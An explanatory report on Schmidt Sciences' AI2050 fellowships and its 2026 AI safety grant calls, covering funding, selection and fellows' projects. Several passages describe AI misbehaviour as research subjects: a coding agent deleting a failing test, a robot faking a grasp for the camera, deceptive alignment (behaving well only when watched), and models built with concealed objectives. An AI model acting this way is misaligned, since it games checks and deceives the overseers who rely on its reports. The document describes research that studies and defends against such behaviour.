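# Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 Fellowships as Funding for Academic AI Safety Research

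## What are the AI2050 fellowships, and what do they pay?

AI2050 is a fellowship programme that pays researchers, most of them university professors, to work on hard problems in artificial intelligence (AI). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy started the programme in 2022. They fund it and now run it through Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit they founded in 2024. The programme has had 127 fellows in five yearly cohorts. Some work on AI safety, but the programme also funds drug discovery, labour economics, climate research and art.

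AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by failure, misuse or pursuing the wrong goals. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is a small example of misalignment. When Schmidt Sciences joined a separate alignment grant scheme, AI2050's director, Mark Greaves, spoke of ensuring "that AI system behavior is aligned with human values". This is slightly broader, since people's values and their instructions can differ.

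Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its donors backed AI safety research early, and grantmakers with roots in the movement have since supplied much of the field's philanthropic money, so safety researchers take an interest in a funder from outside EA. When a few like-minded donors pay for much of a field, one change of strategy can end the funding of several groups at once, and an academic whose project does not fit those donors' view of the problem has few other places to apply.

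The Schmidts' outlook partly overlaps with that of the safety field. When Schmidt Sciences announced grants under a separate safety programme, Eric Schmidt warned that AI systems might "act in ways that contradict human values and interests". But he said of the 2025 AI2050 fellowships that "AI is underhyped", above all in its potential for good (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *Penn professor named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*, 2025).

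### From Schmidt Futures to Schmidt Sciences

AI2050 began in February 2022 at Schmidt Futures, the Schmidts' earlier philanthropic organisation. Schmidt Futures announced that the couple would commit $125 million over five years to researchers around the world at different career stages. The money would go to individual academics, according to Arab News' *Ex-Google Eric Schmidt launches $125m fund to back AI research* (2022), which drew on a Financial Times report.

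Eric Schmidt and James Manyika conceived the programme and became its co-chairs. Schmidt had chaired the US National Commission on Artificial Intelligence from 2018 to 2021, and AI2050 grew partly out of *The Age of AI*, the book he wrote with Henry Kissinger and Dan Huttenlocher. Manyika had been an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019. He was also Google's head of technology when AI2050 launched, and a senior vice president there in late 2024. A researcher who wants distance from the companies building the most advanced AI may care that Manyika has held senior posts at Google and Schmidt once ran it. Both men were still co-chairs in October 2026 (Moore and Halpern, 2026, *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*).

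Every fellow's project has to relate to what the programme calls its motivating question. Fellows have to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has proved "hugely beneficial to society", then explain which problems people solved and which opportunities they took to get there. Possible answers include keeping AI systems from causing harm and developing a new medicine. The question came with a working list of hard problems, now ten, which guides the choice of projects.

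Schmidt Futures named five Senior Fellows at the launch. One was Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at the University of California, Berkeley. His project aimed to make AI easier to interpret and provably safe, according to the center's *Schmidt Futures Launches AI2050 to Protect Our Human Future* (2022). AI2050 has therefore funded safety work since it began, though the other Senior Fellows included a legal philosopher and an economist who studies the digital economy. Schmidt Futures announced the first Early Career Fellows that November in *Fifteen Early Career Fellows Selected to Solve Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

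AI2050 moved from Schmidt Futures to Schmidt Sciences partway through the naming of its second cohort. Schmidt Futures named the seven Senior Fellows for 2023, and Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced that year's nineteen Early Career Fellows in March 2024. The new organisation had taken over the core of Schmidt Futures' science work, and AI2050 became part of its AI and advanced computing arm. Little else changed, as the programme kept its chairs, its question and its $125 million commitment. Greaves, executive director under Schmidt Futures, holds the same post on Schmidt Sciences' current staff list.

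### Who the two fellowships are for

The Senior Fellowship is for established leaders who have made significant contributions to their field, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* page. The Early Career Fellowship is for postdoctoral researchers and for academics who do not yet have tenure, anywhere in the world. Both are meant for ambitious work, often across disciplines, that ordinary funders tend to turn down. Schmidt Sciences picks fellows through closed nominations, so researchers cannot apply for either fellowship.

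The career stages fit academics best, but fellows do not strictly need a university post. Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety, became an Early Career Fellow in 2023, and Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, became one in 2025.

Schmidt Sciences generally reserves 15 early career awards and 5 senior awards a year, and adds more when the candidate pool is unusually strong. Only the 2022 cohort matched both numbers, and the early career group has grown by at least one person every year since.

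Schmidt Sciences' current description of the fellowships says both kinds last three years, while an older version said two. The change came with the 2025 cohort, whose funding runs over three years, according to *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo, Melanie Weber* (Manning, 2025). The extra year matters to academics because a doctoral student takes more than two years to train, and a supervisor whose grant ends midway has to find other funding for the rest.

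### The five cohorts and their money

In the first two years, Schmidt Futures announced the fellowships separately, each with its own budget. It gave no sum for the first five Senior Fellows when it launched the programme. For the seven Senior Fellows of 2023, it set aside up to $7 million for two-year projects, according to Peltz's California Institute of Technology notice, *Anima Anandkumar and Fei-Fei Li*.

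Since Schmidt Sciences named its third cohort in December 2024, announcements have given a single total for both fellowships (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). The latest total appears in university notices from October 2026, including Carnegie Mellon University's *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026). The averages in the table are calculated from the announced sums.

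| Cohort | Early Career | Senior | Announced sum | Length | Average per fellow per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15 | 5 | Up to $4 million (early career only) | 2 years | About $133,000 (early career only) | Schmidt Futures |
| 2023 | 19 | 7 | Up to $5.5 million (early career) and up to $7 million (senior) | 2 years | About $240,000 | Schmidt Sciences; Schmidt Futures |
| 2024 | 20 | 5 | Up to $12 million | 2 years | About $240,000 | Schmidt Sciences |
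| 2025 | 21 | 7 | More than $18 million | 3 years | About $214,000 | Manning |
| 2026 | 22 | 6 | Up to $16 million | 3 years | About $190,000 | Kohlhaas |

Those averages need care because they combine two awards of very different sizes. A cohort with more Senior Fellows has a higher average even if the size of each award is unchanged. The averages also rest on what the funder announced, not what it paid, and most of the announced totals are maximums. The 2025 headline was that Schmidt Sciences "awards $18M", but the text beneath it described the 28 scholars as "eligible to receive" more than that amount. The University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery* similarly describes the 2026 fellows as eligible for up to $16 million.

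The average award per fellow was $480,000 in 2024, about $643,000 in 2025 and about $571,000 in 2026. It has grown since 2024 because awards now cover three years, but the average funding per fellow per year of the award has fallen by about a fifth.

These totals cover other research as well as AI safety. In the 2026 cohort, for example, Sahar Abdelnabi, a member of the European machine learning research network ELLIS, will study how AI agents that work together come to trust one another too much. Maddison will use his award to get more out of scarce data in the search for new medicines.

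### What one fellow can expect

The only published limit per person for Early Career Fellows dates from 2022 and 2023, when each could receive up to $300,000 over two years. The cohort budgets averaged about $267,000 per fellow in 2022 and $289,000 in 2023. Funding for the seven Senior Fellows of 2023 averaged up to $1 million each.

The 2026 notices from Carnegie Mellon and Toronto give a total for the cohort but no limit per person. David Danks, a philosopher and data scientist at the University of Virginia and a 2026 Senior Fellow, will receive $1 million over three years, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*. If the other five Senior Fellows receive the same amount, $10 million remains for the 22 Early Career Fellows, which is about $450,000 each, or roughly $150,000 a year.

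This is an inference from a single award, and Schmidt Sciences has not confirmed it. If it is right, Early Career Fellows now get about as much per year as the old limit allowed, for one year longer. Most of the fall in the yearly average would then come from the Senior Fellows, whose $1 million once covered two years and now covers three.

The same calculation gives less consistent results for the cohorts in between. If Senior Fellows received $1 million each, each Early Career Fellow would have received $350,000 in 2024, which is above the old two-year limit, and about $520,000 over three years in 2025. Either the early career award had already risen by 2024 or the Senior Fellows of those years received more than $1 million. A nominee would do best to treat $450,000 as a rough guide and ask the programme for the actual figure.

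### Compute, collaboration and meetings

Fellows may also receive funding beyond the award for collaborations and computing resources, according to Kohlhaas. The Daily Pennsylvanian described the computing money in 2025 as support for "exceptional computational needs". This money could matter as much as the grant for safety research, because experiments on large language models need many specialised chips, and renting them can cost more than a university group has to spend. But the extra funding isn't guaranteed and the announcements don't give amounts, so applicants can't rely on it when budgeting.

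The collaboration money goes to joint projects between fellows, who meet once a year to present their findings. The cohorts include philosophers, economists and biologists, so a safety researcher will meet people there who seldom attend machine learning conferences. Schmidt Sciences also offers Early Career Fellows introductions to people outside research who could use or spread their results. Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* also lists membership of the funder's wider network of experts as a benefit.

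As a condition of the funding, AI2050 expects fellows to publish their work and release it as open source, according to Schmidt Sciences' page about the programme. Most academics would do so anyway, but the policy could be awkward for someone who studies how to break a model's safeguards, because researchers in that field sometimes withhold details that would help an attacker. Schmidt Sciences lists no exception for such work on that page.

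### After the five-year pledge

The five years, counted from the launch, end in February 2027. The 2026 fellows' awards run until about 2029, so Schmidt Sciences has already committed to payments beyond that period. Its programme page gives no closing date and does not mention whether a new pledge will follow. In its description of the fellowships, Schmidt Sciences still promises a new class of Senior Fellows each year.

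The $125 million pledge may not be exhausted. The announced sums total about $62.5 million, excluding only the first five Senior Fellows, who would bring the total to $67.5 million at $1 million each. Some of the remainder has presumably been spent on computing, joint projects, meetings and staff, but Schmidt Sciences has published no breakdown, and an unspent balance would not oblige the Schmidts to name another cohort. The longer awards and larger early career groups of the past two years suggest that the programme will continue, so a 2027 cohort seems likely, though Schmidt Sciences has not promised one.

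## How are fellows chosen, and what can a safety researcher apply for?

Nobody can apply for an AI2050 fellowship, because Schmidt Sciences gathers nominations privately. Eligible safety researchers can instead apply to the organisation's open calls for proposals. Schmidt Sciences took part in three such calls on AI safety in 2026, and the largest offered $5 million or more for a single project.

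Grant directories can mislead researchers about how to apply for AI2050. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, gives the target date as "rolling deadlines or periodic funding windows" and advises readers to plan backwards from it. It also lists eligibility rules that are not in AI2050's own description of the fellowships, such as a PhD within the past ten years. Yet its separate listing for the Early Career Fellowship correctly describes a closed process with no self-nomination. Researchers can ignore any deadline they find for AI2050.

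### What happens after a nomination

Schmidt Sciences' job advertisement *Associate, AI2050* is the fullest public account of the selection process. The associate manages selection and review for both fellowships, working with the director of the organisation's AI institute to assess candidates and their proposals internally, carry out due diligence and coordinate expert reviews. After Schmidt Sciences approves an award, the associate sets it up with a grants manager, then keeps in touch with the fellow's team to track progress. The advertisement lists these as duties rather than ordered steps, so experts may see a proposal before staff have ruled anyone out.

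The mention of proposals suggests that nominees must submit a research plan at some point, so a nomination only gets someone into the competition. The advertisement also asked for two to four years' work experience and expertise in at least one of the hard problems. The first person to read a proposal on deception in language models may therefore be an expert in a different problem, and a nominee would be wise to write an opening page that a scientist from another field can follow.

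Schmidt Sciences does not publish who may nominate, how many people it considers, how reviewers score them or what share of nominees succeed. Under its broad stated criteria, awards go to exceptional work on one or more of the listed problems. University announcements add little about selection. Moore and Halpern's, for example, describes the careers and projects of MIT's 2026 fellows. Fellows' own accounts of being nominated are hard to find.

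### Improving the odds of a nomination

Any advice to would-be nominees has to be inferred from who has become a fellow. The first 99 fellows came from 42 institutions in eight countries, according to The American Bazaar. Schmidt Sciences' list shows 26 of the 99 at MIT, Stanford or Berkeley. Nominators may favour people they already know, but these universities also employ many of the leading AI researchers, so selection purely on merit could produce a similar pattern. The list also includes academics at Marist University, Arizona State University and three Indian institutions, so working somewhere less famous doesn't rule anyone out.

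Published work on a listed problem is probably the best preparation. A nominator can more easily make the case for a researcher who has several papers on that problem, and an outside expert can check that case.

Knowing the people around the programme should also help. AI2050 regularly brings its fellows together with other AI researchers, and fellows are plausible people to ask for names, though Schmidt Sciences has not said that it asks them. Researchers can also become known through the open calls. Maksym Andriushchenko, a machine learning researcher at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, was already on Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* page for its Science of Trustworthy AI programme when he became an Early Career Fellow in 2026. Michael Belinsky, who led the organisation's first round of safety grants, also advises AI2050. Staff who have watched someone run a project know more about that person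 than they could learn from a CV, though Andriushchenko's case alone doesn't show that a grant leads to a fellowship.

A nominee may have little time to write the proposal, so it helps to have a short outline of a three-year project ready. AI2050 looks for work that is hard to fund elsewhere, so the outline should explain why ordinary funders would turn the project down.

Three of the 2025 Early Career Fellows were "incoming" assistant professors, so a researcher can be nominated before starting a faculty job. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave had no faculty post, but they are only two of the first 75 Early Career Fellows. Both lead nonprofit safety organisations, so their selection is weak evidence that an independent researcher would be chosen.

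### The Science of Trustworthy AI call

The largest of the 2026 calls came from Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI programme, which invited technical research on how to understand, predict and control risks from frontier AI systems, the most capable models of the day. The call closed to proposals on 17 May 2026, but its terms are the best available guide to the programme's next call.

Schmidt Sciences organised the call around a research agenda with three aims. The first is to explain and forecast misalignment in models that have been through safety training but still go wrong when conditions change or over a long interaction. The agenda defines a system's goal as "what it reliably steers toward across contexts", so researchers can study a model's goals without first settling whether it has anything like intentions. Topics include specification gaming, in which a model exploits a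 flaw in the objective it was trained on, and whether researchers can find measurable warning signs before a failure appears in use.

The second aim is better tests and remedies. Schmidt Sciences wants tests with construct validity, meaning they measure what they are supposed to measure, and predictive validity, meaning their results predict behaviour in real use. The tests should also remain informative when developers train models to pass them. Many of today's tests do not, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. The organisation also wants remedies that change what a model learns as well as what it says.

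The agenda's third aim concerns AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and risks that arise when several systems interact. It includes research on amplified oversight, which covers techniques that help a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system. In one, two models debate a question in front of a judge. In another, people split a task into parts small enough to check. Most research on these techniques has been theoretical, and Schmidt Sciences wants experiments that show when they work and when they fail.

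Applicants could choose between two tiers, both for projects of one to three years:

- Tier 1 offered up to $1 million.
- Tier 2 offered $1 million to $5 million or more.

Even the Tier 1 limit is about twice the likely size of an Early Career Fellowship. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in ambitious Tier 2 proposals, but it set a higher bar for them and gave priority to projects that were a primary focus for the lead researcher. This priority puts a professor with several other large grants at a disadvantage. Schmidt Sciences also preferred collaborations between several labs, which are harder to arrange for someone who has just started a group.

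Individuals, teams, universities, national laboratories and nonprofit research organisations could apply from any country. Schmidt Sciences capped indirect costs, the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration, at 10%. Applicants could request money for computing or access to Schmidt Sciences' own machines. The organisation also offered help from software engineers and credits for commercial models.

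Staff and outside reviewers judged proposals on their fit with the agenda, scientific rigour, potential impact, feasibility, team and cost. The impact criterion set this call apart from an ordinary machine learning grant because applicants had to argue plausibly that their work would reduce risks from frontier systems. A technically strong project with no clear link to those risks would have been a poor fit.

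### Repairing a weak proposal

Schmidt Sciences also published four common reasons proposals are not competitive. An invented example shows how to apply them. A researcher proposes a benchmark of 5,000 questions to measure whether AI agents are honest, along with a public dashboard, some new training methods and a study of agents working in teams. To fix the proposal, the researcher could keep the subject of honesty but study only whether a short test can predict how often a coding agent will falsely report that its program works.

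| Reason for failure | Weak version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| No core focus | A benchmark, a dashboard, training methods and a team study share one budget | All the work serves the question about false reports |
| A benchmark without a credible argument for its validity | The researcher assumes that a high score means an honest agent | The researcher compares scores on the short test with behaviour in long coding tasks, then trains a model to pass the test and checks whether it still predicts that behaviour |
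| Vague methods | "We will explore ways to make agents more honest" | The researcher runs 12 models on 400 tasks, keeps full logs and uses general coding skill as a baseline |
| No account of what success or failure would mean | "The benchmark will be useful to the community" | Success gives developers a cheap check before release, and failure shows that this short test cannot replace monitoring of long tasks |

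The argument for validity takes the most work. An agent may report success because it lost track of an error message, which is a mistake, not dishonesty. The researcher should therefore count a false report as dishonest only when the logs show that the agent still had access to the error message. If weaker coding agents also make more false reports, the honesty test may only be measuring skill, which is the problem the baseline addresses.

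A reviewer could still object that 12 models are too few for a firm correlation, or that the result may not hold outside coding. The applicant should admit both limits and explain what the study could still show. With those changes, the project would suit Tier 1. In a Tier 2 version, several labs might test the same prediction in medicine or scientific research.

### The interpretability call

In 2026, Schmidt Sciences ran a separate call for interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model to explain its behaviour. The call offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years that use interpretability to detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer models away from it. Applications closed on 26 May.

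For detection, the call defined deception as a model saying or doing something that conflicts with what its internal workings represent as true, so an ordinary factual error would not count. Schmidt Sciences wanted interpretability tools that detect deception better than methods with no access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), such as questioning the model.

Schmidt Sciences excluded general interpretability research unless the applicant tied it to deception. But it welcomed negative results showing that ordinary training methods consistently beat steering methods inspired by interpretability, so a sceptic of interpretability could have written a competitive proposal.

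The organisation described the call as a pilot that could lead to a significantly larger investment if it showed meaningful progress. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* also describes a planned competition in which teams will try to find deceptive behaviours without knowing in advance what they are.

### The multi-agent safety call

The third call was about what happens when many AI agents run by different people and companies interact. For example, agents might collude, or a failure in one might spread to the rest. Schmidt Sciences manages the fund with a charity called the Cooperative AI Foundation, the AI company Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google's philanthropic arm. The partners have $10 million to give, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. Applicants could ask for either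 up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million, over one or two years.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* excluded research on the safety of a single agent, as well as purely philosophical work or simple game theory with no credible route to realistic agents. The organisation placed particular weight on realistic test environments because researchers need them to compare methods for detecting or preventing failures.

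Junior faculty can compete, and grants can pay for PhD students, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Independent researchers can also apply, but they must join an eligible nonprofit or find a fiscal sponsor (an organisation that manages a grant on someone else's behalf) before they receive any money. The funders do not accept letters of support, so newcomers are not at a disadvantage if they lack famous referees.

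The partner that pays for a project may add its own conditions. A researcher who doesn't want money from an AI company should ask which partner would fund the award before accepting it.

Applicants may also have to meet an earlier deadline set by their own university. According to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, its researchers had to submit their final materials to the university's grants office at least five business days before this call's 8 August deadline.

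### One-year payments

Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects in these programmes through a series of one-year gifts or grants. Each new payment depends on the progress the team reports, so a three-year award does not guarantee three years of money. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) and the multi-agent call both include this condition.

A professor with only one year of funding may not want to promise a postdoctoral researcher a three-year post, and some universities forbid it. Schmidt Sciences will consider paying several years in advance for a specific post if the university can show that its rules or local law require it. A professor who expects to hire should raise this with the grants office before submitting a budget.

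### Earlier awards and the next call

The safety grants began with the AI Safety Science programme. In February 2025 it awarded $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The Center for AI Safety provided computing support and OpenAI gave access to its models. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned of extreme risks from AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his book *AI Snake Oil*. Safety researchers therefore did not need to share one view of AI's dangers to win a grant.

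Aylin Caliskan, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, later received $300,000 from the 2025 round of Science of Trustworthy AI. Her project examines when language models show motivated reasoning, the human habit of arguing towards a preferred conclusion, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). Her grant and the 2025 average are far below the limits in the 2026 Trustworthy AI call, so a first-time applicant might do better requesting a few hundred thousand dollars than the maximum.

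Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on the Trustworthy AI and interpretability calls by summer 2026, and on the multi-agent call by autumn. In late October, the news on its homepage covered the 2026 AI2050 fellows but no awards from these calls. Successful applicants may already have heard privately.

All three calls have closed, and the homepage showed no new one on AI safety. The Trustworthy AI agenda came out in February 2026, and the first information session followed in March. If Schmidt Sciences follows the same timetable next year, the next call would open in early 2027, but it has not announced one.

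## Which safety researchers are fellows, and how is their work described?

Several well-known AI safety researchers hold AI2050 fellowships. Stuart Russell joined in 2022, Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Hendrycks in 2023, and Roger Grosse in 2024. At least 4 of the 56 fellows in the 2025 and 2026 cohorts work on alignment or risks from advanced AI, or at least 9 if robustness, privacy and reliability are included.

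### The ten hard problems

Manyika (2023), in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, sorted AI2050's ten hard problems into four groups, shown here in shortened wording.

| Group | Problems |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 1. Scientific and technical limits of current AI<br>2. Safety, security, robustness and performance<br>3. Control and alignment of increasingly powerful AI |
| Impact | 4. Using AI on humanity's greatest challenges<br>5. Economic disruption and opportunity<br>6. Access to AI and participation in building it |
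| Responsibility | 7. Responsible research and deployment<br>8. Misuse, competition and coordination between countries and companies |
| Co-evolution | 9. Adapting governments and other institutions<br>10. What it means to be human in the age of AI |

Manyika uses "solve" loosely. It can mean making enough progress to stay well ahead of a problem as AI advances.

Most safety research fits problem 2, 3 or 8. Problem 2 covers failures that cause harm or reduce public trust in AI, especially where the stakes for society are high. Manyika's examples include bias, false statements, weak security, loss of privacy and systems that nobody can explain. Training a medical model to flag uncertain answers would fit here.

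Problem 3 concerns more powerful systems and eventually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its examples include systems whose goals drift or were badly specified, systems that improve themselves, catastrophic risks, and "provably beneficial systems". The last of these closely matches Russell's 2022 project.

Problem 8 is about the people, companies and governments that use AI or compete over it. Manyika lists misuse, autonomous weapons, races in which developers neglect safety, and verifiable treaties. He also includes governing the arrival of AGI, so the problem covers a political scientist's research on extreme risks too.

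The problems overlap. Security appears in both problems 2 and 8. Systems of several AI agents appear in problem 1 as something to develop and in problem 3 as a source of risk, so a researcher who studies them could present the same work under either. The list dates from June 2023, but Manyika expected it to change, and a nominee need not worry if a newer topic is missing.

The "Capabilities" group, which includes alignment, has the stated purpose of developing "more capable and more general AI" that is also safe and useful. Some safety researchers may dislike this grouping because many in the field see rapid progress in capabilities as part of the danger. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on the whole list in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*. They argued that capability research already has an industry behind it, and that faster progress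 leaves society less time to prepare.

The grouping may matter little in practice, because Schmidt Sciences labels alignment separately on fellows' profiles. It lists Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT computer scientist and 2022 fellow, under "Alignment" (*Dylan Hadfield-Menell*) and Luke Zettlemoyer, who works on how language models learn from raw text, under "Capabilities" (*Luke Zettlemoyer*). A third label, "Assurance", corresponds to problem 2.

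### Incompetent systems and competent ones

Leech and colleagues separate problems 2 and 3 by the cause of the harm. In problem 2 the system is bad at its task, while in problem 3 it is competent but pursues something its users did not intend.

A delivery robot that drives into a glass door has the first kind of problem. The review's example of the second is a robot that OpenAI trained in 2017 to grasp a ball. People judged its attempts from a fixed viewpoint, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. Better perception would help the delivery robot, but greater skill might only make the other robot's false grasps more convincing.

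Problems 2 and 3 therefore need partly different methods. For problem 2, researchers can test a system under difficult conditions, monitor it, and teach it to recognise inputs unlike its training data. Those methods also help with problem 3, but a capable system might learn to behave well only when it detects monitoring. The review calls this deceptive alignment and warns that harsher penalties for bad behaviour could favour systems that hide it more patiently.

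Still, the boundary is blurred. The review also describes alignment as a kind of robustness, since a system has to keep the right goals in new situations. Schmidt Sciences has classified the same fellow both ways, under problem 2 in an earlier version of its *Roger Grosse* and under "Alignment" in the current one.

### What the safety fellows are working on

Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who also works on Anthropic's alignment team, wants to help developers build safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*, his project aims to work out which properties of a model changed during a stage of training. It also aims to find rare behaviours, such as carrying out "malign plans", or to put an upper limit on their probability.

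A little arithmetic shows why the second part is hard. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 randomly chosen requests and see no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of that result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be about 95% confident that the rate is lower. But at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the model would fail a million times in a billion requests. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the model doesn't behave better during tests.

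Adam Gleave's project looks for hidden behaviours in advanced models. One team will build models with concealed objectives, and another will develop tools to find and remove them. Because the first team knows what it hid, the researchers can check whether the tools work. The description in Schmidt Sciences' *Adam Gleave* covers both deliberate tampering and objectives that a model acquires by accident in training. Schmidt Sciences lists the project under "Assurance", although a competent model with a concealed objective is close to the review's description of problem 3.

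Francis Bach, a research director at the French national institute Inria and a 2026 Senior Fellow, plans an outside check on AI systems that use tools, plan experiments or make recommendations. According to ELLIS, his framework will compare a system's behaviour with explicit safety constraints, then assess whether the evidence supports an action, the system needs more information, or it should defer.

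Two Early Career Fellows in Bach's cohort work at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. Sahar Abdelnabi will build layered defences for groups of AI agents that trust one another too readily. These defences will combine limits in the system's design with learned reasoning and policy controls. Maksym Andriushchenko will study how to measure AI's capabilities and risks.

At Carnegie Mellon, Andrea Bajcsy will develop ways to steer robots whose general-purpose models can behave unpredictably after deployment. The methods should help a robot predict the consequences of its actions and ask for help. According to Kohlhaas, her colleague Daniel Fried wants AI agents to be able to verify one another's commitments in ways people can follow.

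### How much of the programme is safety work?

Which fellows count as safety researchers depends on how safety is defined. A narrow definition includes only projects on alignment or risks from advanced AI, while a wide one also includes work on robustness, privacy and reliability.

The 2026 count is based on descriptions of 11 of the 28 projects, and some of these descriptions are only a line long. Andriushchenko and Abdelnabi meet the narrow rule, and Bach, Bajcsy and Fried meet the wide one. Bach is a borderline case because a check on when AI should defer to people could count as alignment.

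The remaining six projects address other topics. Bernhard Schölkopf will develop models that learn cause and effect by acting and experimenting, and Akari Asai will build agents that support scientific discovery. Moore and Halpern describe Sendhil Mullainathan's project as turning patterns that AI detects into testable theories, and Alex Damian's as making AI training more effective. Chris Maddison works on drug discovery, and Juan Carlos Perdomo studies how public institutions allocate scarce services.

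The 2025 count is weaker because it uses only one full project description, Gleave's, and brief details of seven other fellows' projects, research areas or labels. Gleave and Natasha Jaques, of the University of Washington and Google DeepMind, meet the narrow rule. Schmidt Sciences' *Natasha Jaques* gives her label as "Alignment". The wide rule adds Dawn Song and Christian Schroeder de Witt, both under "Assurance". Schmidt Sciences' *Dawn Song* lists AI safety and security among her interests, and Schmidt Sciences' *Christian Schroeder de Witt* describes research on securing systems of AI agents.

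| Cohort | Fellows | Fellows with some project or research detail | Narrow rule | Wide rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 28 | 8 | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| 2026 | 28 | 11 | At least 2 | At least 5 |
| Both | 56 | 19 | At least 4 (7%) | At least 9 (16%) |

The true figures are probably higher than these minimums. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin researchers win Schmidt Sciences AI2050 fellowships*, for example, mentions 2025 projects on explainable AI and privacy, which could add one or two to the wide count. Among the 11 projects described for 2026, the shares are 18% and 45%, but those projects are not a random sample, and several come from institutions with strong safety groups.

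A reasonable guess is that 10% to 20% of fellows meet the narrow rule and 20% to 45% meet the wide one. If funding were split equally among fellows, the narrow group would receive $1.6 million to $3.2 million of the 2026 cohort's maximum of $16 million. One large grant from the Trustworthy AI call could exceed the narrow group's total.

Safety is nevertheless a stated theme of the programme. Bothwell (2025), writing for Cambridge's Institute of Astronomy, divided that year's projects into building AI scientists, designing "safer and more trustworthy AI models" and improving biological and medical research. In the same cohort, Tess Smidt's models of molecules and materials (Schmidt Sciences, *Tess Smidt*) and Michael Albergo's work on the mathematics of generative models (Harvard SEAS) fall outside safety. Tri Dao will develop systems that learn through experimentation (Princeton Computer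 Science, *Tri Dao and Ellen Zhong named AI2050 Fellows by Schmidt Sciences*).

### Reliability, trust and catastrophe

Schmidt Sciences presents AI2050 as a programme about benefits. In December 2024, it announced the new cohort under a headline about "beneficial AI" and described research that "fully realizes the potential of AI to benefit humanity". Many descriptions of safety projects also use language that would suit an ordinary engineering grant, though some name a danger more openly than others.

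| Fellow | Danger described | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse | "potentially catastrophic capabilities" | Techniques for safety cases |
| Gleave | "concealed objectives that could lead to harmful actions" | "transparent and trustworthy" systems that benefit society |
| Bach | AI actions without enough evidence behind them | An outside check on reliability |
| Abdelnabi | Too much trust between agents | Secure, private systems that resist manipulation |
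| Perdomo | Public decisions that use AI without sound foundations | "efficient, fair, and trustworthy" allocation |

Gleave's description fits the pattern best. It is about an AI system with a secret goal, but it compares the work to fixing software vulnerabilities and ends with society enjoying the advances of AI. Grosse's description begins with AGI systems learning catastrophic capabilities and ends with malign plans. His cohort of fellows was announced under the "beneficial AI" headline.

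Manyika also names catastrophic risks and self-improving systems directly in the hard problems list. Schmidt Sciences seems willing to use such language, even if its announcements lead with the benefits.

The word "trustworthy" is a poor guide to a project's subject. Schmidt Sciences' profile *Juan Carlos Perdomo* applies it to systems that help decide which patients see a doctor and which students get extra tutoring. This work is useful but has little to do with alignment. Readers searching the fellows' profiles for safety research will learn more from the failure each project tries to prevent.

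It is also unclear who chose the milder wording. FAR.AI, Gleave's institute, used almost the same text in *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025), so he or his colleagues may have written it. The descriptions of Bach's and Abdelnabi's projects come from a research network's news page for general readers, and the proposals themselves may be blunter.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which Grosse co-authored, is on the subject of his project. It studies each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query will produce a particular unwanted behaviour. A model in mass use receives far more queries than testers could try, so it is more likely to receive one that is unusually risky. The method therefore uses the largest probabilities seen in a small test to forecast risks at that larger scale.

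Jones and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a model that seems safe in a small beta test but reveals dangerous information while handling billions of requests. A company preparing to release a product would recognise that concern. AI2050's description of Grosse's project is more alarming, as it mentions AGI systems and malign plans. The shared subject doesn't establish that AI2050 paid for the paper, since Grosse also works at Anthropic.

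### Does the framing change the research?

Mild wording could still affect what researchers do. A nominee who thinks reviewers prefer "reliability" to "loss of control" might change a proposal's title and then change the experiments to match. Over three years, the project could move towards failures that already trouble customers, because these failures are easier to measure and explain. Doctoral students on the grant would then learn to study them.

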